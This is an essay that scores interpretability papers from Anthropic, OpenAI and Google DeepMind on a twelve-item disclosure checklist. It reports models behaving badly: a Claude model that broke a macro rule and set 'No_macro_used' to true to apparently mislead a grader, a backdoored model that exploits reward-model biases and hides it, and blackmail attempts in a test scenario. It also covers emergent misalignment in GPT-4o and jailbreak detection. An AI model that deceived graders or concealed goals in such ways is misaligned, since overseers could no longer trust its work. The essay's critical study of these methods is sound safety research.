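High scores may also partly reflect skill at filling in forms. In 2025, Wan and colleagues gave companies example answers for the first time. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and almost all of its answers follow the format of the examples. The examples may have helped IBM understand what to disclose, which would be a good outcome. But companies could also learn to imitate good answers to the twelve items, so scorers should check that each answer contains the required fact.

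### Language models as scorers

A language model could search far more papers than people have time to read. Wan and colleagues built an agent on Claude 4 to find information, while people decided the scores. The agent found more information than the human team did for five of the six companies and the same amount for the sixth.

The agent did best on information about policies and products, which was scattered across many documents. On questions about how a company built its model, it found at most one thing per company that the team had missed, and it missed up to eight that the team had found. Wan and colleagues suggest that these questions required reading a few documents in depth. Scoring an interpretability paper mostly requires the same kind of reading, so the agent's overall record probably overstates how well it would do. The agent also returned passages that only looked relevant,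 and the team often needed considerable expertise to tell them from relevant ones.

Bai and colleagues found that agreement dropped when their evaluator couldn't run the code, which is another reason for caution. Nobody has tested a language model on the twelve items themselves.

For now, a language model is probably most useful as an extra searcher after both people have finished. It could look again for every item marked "not found" and return any relevant quotation it finds, word for word and with its location. A person can quickly check that the quotation is in the paper, then decide whether it answers the item. If the paper comes from Anthropic, it would be sensible to use another company's model as well as Claude.

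### One reading, open to correction

The scores for the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind papers in the next two sections fall well short of this procedure. Each comes from one scorer's single reading of the public text, with no reply from the authors. There is no kappa to report because there was no second scorer. "Not found" means only that the scorer didn't find the information in that reading.

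If the index is a reliable guide, most scoring mistakes will make scores too low. An increase of 9.71 points out of 100 equals a little over two points out of 24, so a two-point gap between papers is weak evidence that one discloses more than the other. Anyone can correct a score by quoting the passage the scorer missed and giving its location.

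## Scoring three Anthropic papers

Three long papers on Anthropic's website describe different ways to read Claude's internals. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained natural language autoencoders, which produce text readouts, on several models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and looked for words that Claude is disposed to say but hasn't said.

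Each paper makes many claims, so the scores below cover one from each:

- Planning: Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it.
- Test awareness: readouts can detect when Opus 4.6 suspects a test but doesn't say so.
- Silent reasoning: Claude works through unspoken steps using representations of words it could say.

A score of 0 requires either an explicit admission or a search of every appendix and linked document. The search for these scores was shorter, so an item gets a dash instead if no answer was found.

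| Item | Planning | Test awareness | Silent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim, version, layers | 2 (Introduction; Method Overview) | 2 (Evaluating NLAs during training; awareness section) | 2 (Methods) |
| 2. Planned analyses | 1 (Method Overview) | – | – |
| 3. Flow count | – | 1 (awareness section) | 1 (internal reasoning section) |
| 4. Choice of examples | 2 (Introduction) | 1 (Introduction; awareness section) | 1 (appendix on qualitative comparisons) |
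| 5. Failure rate | 1 (Introduction) | 1 (section on confabulations) | 0 (Limitations) |
| 6. Replacement error | – | 1 (Method) | 1 (section on capacity) |
| 7. Accuracy of labels or readouts | – | 1 (Evaluating NLAs during training) | 1 (appendix on quantitative comparisons) |
| 8. Intervention effects | 1 (Planning in Poems) | 1 (awareness section) | 2 (internal reasoning and ablation sections) |
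| 9. Controls | 1 (Planning in Poems) | 1 (awareness section) | 1 (internal reasoning section) |
| 10. Uncertainty | – | – | 2 (internal reasoning section) |
| 11. Open-model version or raw examples | 1 (Method Overview) | 2 (Introduction) | 2 (Code and Replication Information) |
| 12. What is withheld | – | – | – |
| Points located | 9 | 11 | 13 |

The totals can't be used to rank the claims, because five items are open for the planning claim and only two for the silent-reasoning claim. On the six items scored for all three claims, each claim gets 8 out of 12 points.

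Every claim loses a point on item 9 because none of the located passages states that its list of controls is complete. Authors have no reason to say this until someone asks, so the lost point reflects how new the checklist is more than any reluctance at Anthropic to disclose.

### Rhymes planned in advance

Lindsey and colleagues built and traced a stand-in for Claude, in which 30 million features replace the layers that process information at each token. The stand-in uses the original model's attention, which moves information between tokens. The resulting attribution graphs include "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce. Because the graphs describe the stand-in, they are hypotheses about Claude, which the team tested by changing the corresponding features in Claude itself.

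For the planning claim, the team gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line, although the team had expected it to choose a rhyme only at the end of that line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". Steering towards a different rhyme also worked at the line break. As a sensible control, the team tried the same steering at other tokens, where it had no effect.

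Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also describe the published cases as successes and "a biased sample". This disclosure is a clear improvement on *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which reported no such figure.

The estimate of a quarter earns 1 on item 5, but it could mean 10 of 40 prompts or 1,000 of 4,000, so readers can't tell how much searching was done. Reporting the total number of prompts would have earned points on item 3 too. Another team also couldn't apply "satisfying insight" as a definition, because it depends on who is judging.

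The planning claim needs a similar qualification, because the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it investigated. The features may not capture all of Haiku's plans, or Haiku may not always plan, and the paper leaves both possibilities open. "Haiku sometimes plans its rhymes" would be a safer summary than "Haiku plans its rhymes".

The best quantitative evidence for the claim comes from a random sample of 25 poems. The team injected the planned-word features for "rabbit" and "green", and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. Since 70% of 25 is 17.5, the denominator is probably 50 (two words in each poem), with 35 successes. The 95% Wilson interval would then be 56% to 81%, or somewhat wider if the two attempts on each poem tend to succeed or fail together.

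Even a simple outcome like this one needs a definition. The paper prints eight of the altered lines as "success cases", but one of the "rabbit" lines ends with "a timid hare". Perhaps that poem qualified because its "green" line worked, or perhaps the team accepted a close synonym. The answer makes little difference to the conclusion, but a reader would need it to repeat the count.

Some of the paper's other interventions are weaker evidence than they appear. When the team changes a feature, it holds the activations in earlier layers at chosen values, so effects on features in those layers automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues explain that validation in such cases is "trivial" and give most weight to changes in what the model writes, which the poem experiment does show.

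The researchers also finalized their feature labels and groupings before measuring the effects of the interventions. This prevented them from renaming a feature to fit the result, so the paper scores 1 on item 2.

A section on translation has a good example of reporting counts. Haiku seems to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese using many of the same features. Of the 27 features the team classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three simplified graphs. A reader who saw only "20 of 27" would overestimate how similar the three computations are.

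The paper refers readers to a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, for a systematic evaluation of the method. The companion's summary describes graphs for an 18-layer language model. A reader filling in items 6 and 7 would need to check the companion for figures on Haiku itself, because the accuracy of a stand-in for one model doesn't carry over to another.

### Suspicions that Opus 4.6 doesn't voice

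A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The first receives a single activation and writes a description of it in up to about 500 tokens. The second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, but the reward doesn't require the description to be true.

After preliminary training on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, the autoencoders reproduced 30–40% of the variance in the activations. By the end of training, they reproduced 60–80%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scaled every activation to the same length, so these figures measure only how well the descriptions capture an activation's direction. Throughout training, the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 reproduced less of the variance than those for two smaller Claude models.

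The descriptions contain false statements at what the team calls "a substantial rate", and more training didn't reduce it. For a text about Korean historical records, one readout named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the statements and judged broad themes correct more often than details. Statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. These patterns can help readers decide which statements to trust, although the judge also made mistakes.

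However, Haiku could only check statements about the text the model was given. Nobody can look up whether Opus 4.6 believed it was taking a test. If the readouts often invent details about the text, readers have reason to worry that they also invent claims about what the model believed.

The team varied conditions that should make Opus 4.6 more or less likely to suspect a test, and checked whether the readouts changed accordingly. It compared safety and capability tests with ordinary use, steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, and rewrote test questions to sound more realistic. For each transcript, it took readouts at 50 random tokens of the model's response. It counted the whole transcript as aware if an automated grader judged that at least one readout referred to a test.

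| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | 2 of 50 transcripts aware (4%) |
| Tests on which more than 5% of transcripts were aware | 10 of 16 |
| Those among the ten on which the model never voiced a suspicion | 7 |
| Tests on which steering moved awareness in the expected direction | 6 of 6 |
| Tests on which realistic rewrites left awareness equal or lower | 11 of 11, some within noise |

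The team treats the 4% rate in ordinary sessions as an approximate noise floor and counts a test as notable if its rate is above 5%. But that floor comes from only 50 transcripts, so its Wilson interval runs from about 1% to 13%. A test with a 6% rate may not be above the floor, though one with a 40% rate clearly is.

The rule that one flagged readout in 50 is enough to flag a transcript also magnifies small errors. If false alarms were independent, a rate of one in 1,200 readouts would flag 4% of transcripts, and one in 200 would flag 22%. Real false alarms probably cluster in particular transcripts, which would lower the 22% figure. Even so, if the grader raised false alarms slightly more often on exam questions than on programming sessions, the exam questions would look much more suspicious.

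Two authors compared the grader's verdicts on 186 readouts with their own and agreed with 97% of them. That is reassuring, but less so if few of those readouts referred to a test.

A more basic problem is that the grader can count a readout as aware when it shows no suspicion of being tested. Both of the flagged programming sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so the readouts reflected the topic rather than a suspicion. Among the paper's own examples, a readout that mentions "MMLU-style question conventions" (MMLU is a well-known set of exam questions) counts as aware, but one that mentions a "Nigerian exam answer" doesn't. A model can recognise the style of a question without suspecting that it is being tested. Rewriting the question in a more natural style would remove the sign of awareness whether or not the model had suspected a test.

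Steering is better evidence on this point, because the team built the steering direction from two matched prompts, one with a statement that the model was being tested and one without it. Steering along that direction changed the readouts even when the question stayed the same, so they do detect something related to being tested. It is less clear that the same thing is present whenever a readout on an ordinary transcript mentions a benchmark.

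The method can also miss suspicion that the model voices. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 said it suspected a test more often than the readouts detected that suspicion. This is partly because the readouts sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long, but even readouts taken right beside the voiced suspicion missed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that their measure is suited to comparing tests, and that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time. That conclusion fits their results and is more modest than the section's heading, "NLAs can detect unverbalized evaluation awareness".

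The paper's most persuasive case involves early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, readouts referred to the coming language well before the model used it. This led the team to suspect faulty training data, and it later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Readers can accept that finding without trusting the readouts. A flow count would strengthen the case, since readers can't tell how many other odd behaviours the team investigated this way without finding a cause.

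This paper also uses the rabbit poem. The team took the readout at the line break, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" throughout, and steered Opus 4.6 with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited readouts. The main text gives a success rate of roughly 50%. According to the appendix, strong enough steering eliminated "rabbit", and fewer than 80% of the lines ended in "mouse" or "house". As with the timid hare, the rate depends on how success is defined, and these figures may be consistent if the 50% counts only "mouse", or only clean lines.

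### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested their readouts where the right answer was known. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted goal, taken from Anthropic's earlier blind auditing exercise. Its training documents describe 52 invented biases of reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it does so. For example, it adds chocolate to recipes because it has learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

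AI agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated this model with different sets of tools. To succeed, they had to find the root cause, which was that the model had learned about the biases as a documented phenomenon. Agents with readouts could succeed without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any setting. When agents could search only the early training data, which contains the invented documents, they usually found the answer by searching, and the readouts added nothing.

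This is a harder test than a collection of striking transcripts, and the paper reports the unhelpful settings alongside the helpful ones. Two authors calibrated the automated grader carefully, grading 22 reports by hand, adjusting the grader until it matched their grades, and freezing it before applying it to every run. More debatably, they had also extended the grader from an earlier study to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which helps any tool that reads internals. That change is reasonable if the old grader was rejecting correct answers, but it means the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

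The choice of layer matters more. For this test, the team trained its autoencoder just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through produced text about individual biases but not the crucial terms. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use. The autoencoder used to measure test awareness in Opus 4.6 sits two-thirds of the way through, the depth that failed in this test. The models and concepts differ, so this doesn't show that the Opus readouts missed anything, but it is a good reason to report results from several layers.

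Anthropic uses some of this research in its system cards. The case of the Russian answers comes from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. In another example, from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model broke a rule against using macros and then set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The readouts suggested that it was trying to mislead a grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to include readout-based checks for test awareness in future audits. They also label each of their 16 tests with the section of the Opus 4.6 system card where it first appeared, so that readers can compare the documents.

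The caveats matter more in a system card than in a research paper, because a company uses a system card to explain why it considers a model safe to release. An awareness rate reported there would mean little without the rate on ordinary use, the number of transcripts, the layer and the one-in-50 rule.

### Words that Claude could say

Gurnee and colleagues call their tool the Jacobian lens. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, it finds the direction in the activations that, on average, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. If h is an activation at some layer, the lens computes

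$$\text{lens}(h)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J\,h)\big)$$

J is a table of numbers recording how a small change at that layer affects the last layer, averaged over a thousand prompts. "Norm" rescales the result, W_U is the part of the model that converts activations into a score for each word, and "softmax" turns those scores into shares that add up to 1. The output is a ranked list of words.

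Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 when asked to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens listed "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the team swapped how strongly the activations pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant", changing nothing else, the model answered 6.

On 50 questions with one unspoken step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This difference is too uncertain to show that larger models rely more on these representations. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 16-point gap between Haiku and Sonnet runs from about −3 to 35 points. Comparing the models question by question might narrow it.

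The paper's main causal experiment tests whether these word directions matter more than the rest of the activation. The team took 90 questions and, without using the lens, found the average activation associated with each unspoken step. It then split each average into a part made of at most 25 word directions and a remainder.

| What the team swapped | New answer as intended |
|---|---|
| The word directions from the lens | 60% |
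| The part made of word directions (10–15% of the variance) | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the word directions held fixed | 6% |

The Wilson intervals are 51% to 71% for the 61% and 20% to 38% for the 28%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Holding the word directions fixed is a particularly good control, and it suggests that most of the remainder's effect came from later layers turning the remainder back into word directions.

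The lens selects directions for their influence on the model's output, so they were likely to outperform directions that weren't selected for any property. Gurnee and colleagues accept this objection for experiments in which the model just outputs a word. For silent reasoning, they checked whether the "spider" direction contained the answer "8". If it did, swapping the step and swapping the answer should work at the same depth, but swapping the step took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth. This answers the simplest version of the objection. A stronger test would compare word directions with directions that have an equally large average effect on the output but don't correspond to words.

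The evidence that a single word direction serves many purposes is more mixed. If the model uses the same representation of "France" for every question, swapping it for "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The intended answer came first in 76 of 192 such trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the team doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The 192 trials share 16 question templates and a few words per category, so they provide less evidence than 192 unrelated trials would.

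The paper covers side effects well. Removing the ten strongest word directions at each token, across the widest range of layers tested, cut accuracy almost to zero on questions with unspoken steps but had essentially no effect on sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. The model also did much better on maths problems when it could write out its working.

This paper scores 0 on item 5, although it otherwise reports more than the other two. Gurnee and colleagues write that at some positions and layers the top words make no sense to them, and that they "have not characterized this systematically". Acknowledging failures without counting them earns no points under the checklist. Another scorer could give 1, citing tests in the appendix that measure how often the lens recovers a known intermediate step. The table counts those tests under item 7 because they use questions designed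 to have a step that the lens can name.

The omission matters because the lens produces so many words. The main results use about 14 layers in the middle of Sonnet 4.5. At ten words per layer, that is 140 words per token, including repeats, and 14,000 for a 100-token prompt, so someone looking for a sinister word will probably find one. The paper's most convincing examples are therefore the ones that compare models. "Reward" and "bias" repeatedly appeared among the top 25 words in the version of Claude with the planted goal, even at the start of a reply about arithmetic, but never in a model without that goal.

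The words are also open to interpretation, and the two 2026 papers appear to interpret the same kind of episode differently. A rigged tool returns 492 for a sum whose correct answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reports 491 without mentioning the conflict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to deception only at the final answer and concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. Gurnee and colleagues present a similar episode among cases of "deceptive or norm-violating intent" because the lens listed "hiding" and "secret". They also note that "hiding" reflects the instructions, which described tool calls as private. On the evidence given, "following instructions about privacy" fits the episode at least as well as deceptive intent does.

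### One claim with a control and one without

The same paper's claim about blackmail would score lower than its claim about silent reasoning. In the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested in 71% of runs and never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The team then removed 28 word directions, including those for "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". After that, the model said it was being tested in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). Gurnee and colleagues conclude that awareness of the test was one cause of the good behaviour, but not the only one.

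The claim may well be right, but the published comparison is between removing these directions and removing nothing, so readers can't tell what removing 28 unrelated words would have done. The team also picked the 28 words from those the lens had listed on the same six prompts used in the test. The 180 runs are 30 repetitions of each prompt. If runs of the same prompt have a correlation of even 0.1, the 180 runs give about as much information as 46 independent ones.

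Elsewhere, the team did include the missing control. It trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted it with a question, then tested its honesty without interrupting. On 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, the training lowered the model's dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22. Removing the same directions from the untrained model left its score at 0.25, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the increase.

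The control was just as informative on a second test, which used 100 role-playing scenarios. Removing the relevant directions raised the trained model's deception score by 0.18 (from 0.05 to 0.23), but it also raised the untrained model's score by 0.10. More than half of the effect may therefore be unrelated to the training.

### What outsiders can rerun

Both 2026 papers earn full marks on item 11. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released autoencoders for open models, which anyone can try on Neuronpedia. Training takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips and raised the explained variance from 38% to 71%. An independent researcher, Chalnev, developed a closely related method at about the same time, which makes it less likely that the basic idea works only at Anthropic.

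The Jacobian lens takes much less compute to run because it needs no second network. Gurnee and colleagues released the code and the prompts for the experiments in their main text, and Neuronpedia hosts versions for open models. The lens beat two older methods even when the team averaged over only ten prompts instead of a thousand, so a sceptic with modest equipment could test it properly. The most useful outside study would probably count the readouts that make no sense.

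Lindsey and colleagues offer an interactive version of each attribution graph, which scores 1 point. Other researchers' work on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B supports the method, but it can't confirm the 70% success rate on Haiku's poems.

The autoencoder paper includes one of the few experiments that outsiders might hope to repeat on Claude itself. The instructions to Opus 4.6 include a line of code that rewards even numbers, and the user asks for an odd one. The model almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the readouts and steering with the difference produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did. According to the appendix, however, the model's behaviour is brittle and the experiment "appears non-replicable on the public API".

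The team deserves credit for trying this and reporting the result. Anyone who tries again will find a discrepancy in the appendix, where the printed code multiplies the reward by 0.2 but the accompanying text gives the multiplier as 1. According to the text, changing the multiplier can dramatically change the answers.

Item 12 covers who has inspected the original data, because outsiders' work on open models can't replace that inspection. Gurnee and colleagues thank 23 people for feedback on earlier versions of the paper. They include the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory of consciousness that the paper draws on, the philosopher David Chalmers, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Expert feedback on a draft can catch bad arguments and overstated comparisons with the brain. But it isn't an attestation, because the acknowledgement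 doesn't say that any of the 23 saw activations, discarded prompts or anything else that the published paper leaves out. If any of them did, a sentence saying what they checked would be more useful to a sceptical reader than the list of names.

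## Scoring papers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind papers both study activations in closed models, but for different purposes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) investigates why OpenAI's GPT-4o turns malicious after certain kinds of training. (The lead author is not the Wang of the indirect-object study.) *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a detector for requests that could help with cyberattacks.

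The scores cover one claim from each paper:

- OpenAI: a "toxic persona" feature controls whether GPT-4o becomes broadly misaligned.
- Google DeepMind: probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash detect cyberattack requests about as well as far more expensive language models do.

As with the Anthropic papers, a dash means that a search shorter than the full procedure found no answer.

### How OpenAI got from 2.1 million features to ten

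Other researchers had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's team produced the same effect by training on wrong advice in eight fields, such as health and law. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

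To find the cause, the team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. It measured each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after the bad training, and kept the 1,000 features that rose most. It steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at a single strength, took the 40 that caused the most misalignment, and tried 15 strengths for each. The team therefore tested 1,600 combinations of feature and strength (1,000 + 40 × 15), not counting steering in the opposite direction, and its final list had ten features.

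This is the only flow count in the five company papers to earn full marks. The team numbered features by how much their activity rose. The toxic persona feature is number 10, and the other nine on the final list are numbered between 31 and 573. None of the nine features that rose most made the list, and the team doesn't report what they represent. A team that inspected only the ten largest increases would have found just one of the ten features on the final list.

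The count also shows that the toxic persona feature was selected from 1,000 candidates using the same 44 prompts as the paper's main steering results. Features selected this way usually do a little worse on new prompts. Some later tests use a wider set of 179 prompts, though part of that set overlaps with the original 44.

The team also had the advantage of knowing what misbehaviour to look for. When it ranked features using only the training examples, without the test prompts, the toxic persona feature fell to 58th place and two of the ten dropped out of the top 1,000. An auditor who didn't yet know what was wrong with a model would lack those prompts too, and might read dozens of labels before reaching the important one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was a relatively easy case.

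### What the toxic persona feature does

The text that activates the feature most strongly includes jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and quotations from morally dubious people. Showing the strongest examples is a clear rule for choosing them, so the paper scores 1 on item 4. It doesn't get the second point because it includes no random sample and no information on how typical the examples are.

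The team tested its label on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions. OpenAI's o3-mini identified the jailbreaks that told the model to play a transgressive character (persona jailbreaks). The feature's peak activation was higher on the persona jailbreak than on the ordinary instruction in 96% of random pairs, and higher than on another type of jailbreak in 93%. This is good evidence that the feature is related to personas. The paper doesn't report the share of persona jailbreaks that the feature would miss at any threshold, so it scores 1 on item 7. Testing prompts that ask for harmless characters, such as a patient tutor, would have shown whether the feature responds to toxicity or to role-play in general.

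Steering towards the feature made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and steering away from it made the misaligned models behave better. The paper reports steering strength as a multiple of the typical size of the activations. For each feature, the team chose the highest strength that kept garbled and off-topic answers to 10% or less.

The misalignment score is harder to interpret because the team redraws any answer that is garbled, off-topic, a refusal or satirical. Suppose a steered model's first 100 answers include 10 garbled, 40 satirical, 25 malicious and 25 harmless ones. Its score would be about 50%, although only a quarter of its first answers were malicious. The 10% limit appears to cover only garbled and off-topic answers, so it wouldn't prevent this. Several of the ten features are about sarcasm, but the team does measure satirical answers separately, which helps. Item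 8 gets 1 because the paper plots the effects and states the strengths, but gives only an upper limit on garbled answers, not a measured rate for each feature.

"Control" also seems too strong a word for what the toxic persona feature does. Steering with it produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce errors. None of the misaligned models behaved quite like GPT-4o steered with any single feature. It would be safer to call the toxic persona feature the strongest of several that contribute.

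The paper also claims that the feature is active in every emergently misaligned model the team examined. However, an appendix describes models that were trained on human-written answers and also scored as misaligned, and the feature's activation was fairly low in them. The team argues that this is probably a different phenomenon, and it has good reasons, since the misalignment closely tracked incoherence and also appeared after training on harmless data. But the team also cites the feature's low activation as a reason, which makes the claim about "every" model partly true by definition.

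### The missing random direction

The text reports no steering with random directions, but it does report a different control, which earns 1 on item 9. The team steered the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona and measured how well it predicted the training answers. Prediction improved on every dataset of wrong advice and got worse on almost every dataset of correct advice. This suggests that training on bad advice would strengthen the feature because doing so makes the bad answers easier to predict. This control doesn't show how much misalignment steering in a random direction by the same amount would cause.

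The fair comparison for the best of 1,000 features is the best of 1,000 random directions, although steering GPT-4o in a random direction probably wouldn't make it misaligned while keeping it coherent. OpenAI has already done something close to this comparison by steering with 1,000 features at the same strength. Publishing all 1,000 misalignment scores would show whether the toxic persona feature scores far above the rest or only slightly above them, and would require no new experiments.

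Later researchers have set a higher standard. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls a random control with the same number of directions mandatory for its own experiment, and includes a random control for each half of its claim. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's explanation on four open-weight models. Steering single features raised misalignment to as much as 62% in well-behaved models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. These results make OpenAI's explanation more believable, but they can't confirm the effect of feature 10 in GPT-4o.

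### Replacement error as lost computing power

Wang and colleagues list the autoencoder's settings in detail, including its 64 active features per token and 136 billion training tokens. But they don't state in the text how much of GPT-4o's activations the autoencoder reproduces.

OpenAI has reported this kind of figure before, in its 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders for GPT-4. The paper expressed replacement error as lost training compute, based on how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the model running on the reconstruction. If a model trained with a fifth of the original model's compute reaches that loss, the reconstruction has in effect lost 80% of the training compute.

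Readers can grasp an amount of computing power more easily than a rise in loss of 0.3. The conversion also makes the damage hard to dismiss. Loss falls slowly as training grows, so a small increase in loss can equal a lot of computing power. But only the developer knows how loss falls with computing power for its own models, so outsiders can't check the conversion. This is another reason to publish the raw losses.

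The figure would be particularly useful for GPT-4o. The team trained its autoencoder on the base model, before OpenAI turned it into a chat assistant, and then applied the autoencoder to the assistant and the misaligned versions. Earlier research on other models suggests that autoencoders still work fairly well after this kind of transfer, but reconstruction could be worse on the assistant and the misaligned versions. Poor reconstruction would make it more likely that the team missed an important feature because the autoencoder never learned it, though the steering results would still stand.

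The remaining gaps are easier to fix. For the main fine-tuning results, the team trained three versions of each model with different random seeds, but the text gives no interval for the steering effects. It also gives no count of the features that could not be labelled. All ten features on the final list have labels, but one of these, "misc. fiction/narration", is very broad.

OpenAI released the datasets, test prompts and grading instructions, which earns a score of 1 on item 11. Outsiders can use these to study the misbehaviour, but they can't look for feature 10 without the autoencoder and GPT-4o's activations.

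### Short prompts in training, long prompts in testing

Google DeepMind's team wanted to flag dangerous requests without running a second language model on every prompt. Its probes use middle-layer activations that Gemini already computes, so they need less than one ten-thousandth of the compute that a second model would.

According to the appendix, the training data consisted of 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 conversations that gradually turn malicious. The team deliberately tested the probes on different material. The ordinary test prompts came from a different Google product and were all about coding. Other test prompts hid an attack request in computer code and could run to about a million tokens. Training directly on prompts that long cost 22 times as much, so the team looked for a probe that would work on long prompts after training only on short ones.

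| Test | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge | Simple linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.05% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 1.23% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% | 11.41% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.58% | 13.69% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.03% | 6.06% | 99.13% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.25% | 13.51% | 63.32% |
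| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.41% | 8.74% | 70.48% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.46% | 20.65% | 47.56% |

The simple probe fails on long attacks because it averages over the whole prompt. A 50-token request makes up less than 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely changes the average. The selected probe instead takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result.

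Keeping the highest result makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, which offer many more chances for one. If each run of ten tokens had a one-in-a-million chance of looking dangerous, a harmless prompt with 900,000 of these runs would set off the alarm about 59% of the time. Another of the team's probes caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

The paper reports both kinds of error for each type of prompt and explains that security experts labelled the short attacks, so it gets full marks on item 7. The selected probe does better than Flash on long attacks and known jailbreaks, but misses about twice as many multi-turn and rewritten attacks. If one short prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1% of the short prompts the probe flagged would be attacks.

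### A change of weights that changed the winner

The team combined the error rates into a weighted average. A false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. In an earlier version, a missed attack had a weight of 1, but the team raised it after finding that the resulting probes missed far too many attacks.

| | Total error, missed attacks weighted 1 | Total error, missed attacks weighted 5 |
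|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.88% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.94% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.32% | 2.04% |

The selected probe beats both language models with the old weights and loses to both with the new ones. Because the change made Google's probes look worse against them, it is very unlikely to be cherry-picking. The paper discloses the change in an appendix and prints both sets of results, so it scores 1 on item 2. A dated plan would have added little here, but the disclosure matters a lot because the claim "comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash" depends on how a company weighs missed attacks against false alarms.

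The main text says that a related probe "outperforms all LLMs", but the final table gives that probe a total error of 2.50%, which is higher than Flash's or Pro's. Applying the published weights to all nine published error rates also gives 4.2% for the selected probe and 3.1% for Flash, while the reported totals are 2.64% and 2.04%. Perhaps the team left some tests out of the totals. Flash has a lower error than the selected probe either way, but readers can't tell what the reported totals include.

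### How many attacks were in the test?

Readers can often work out the sample size from percentages with two decimal places. The paper's error rates on long attacks include 3.03%, 4.76% and 6.06%, which are 7, 11 and 14 out of 231. The appendix gives the size of this test set as 1,718, but no whole number out of 1,718 rounds to 4.76%. According to the appendix, the team excluded 1,711 of its 2,147 long attacks because they matched requests in the training data, so the figure of 1,718 is probably from before the exclusions.

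The difference affects how much readers should trust the result. If the selected probe missed 7 of 231 long attacks, the 95% Wilson interval for its miss rate is 1.5% to 6.1%. With the same miss rate on 1,718 attacks, the interval would be 2.3% to 4.0%.

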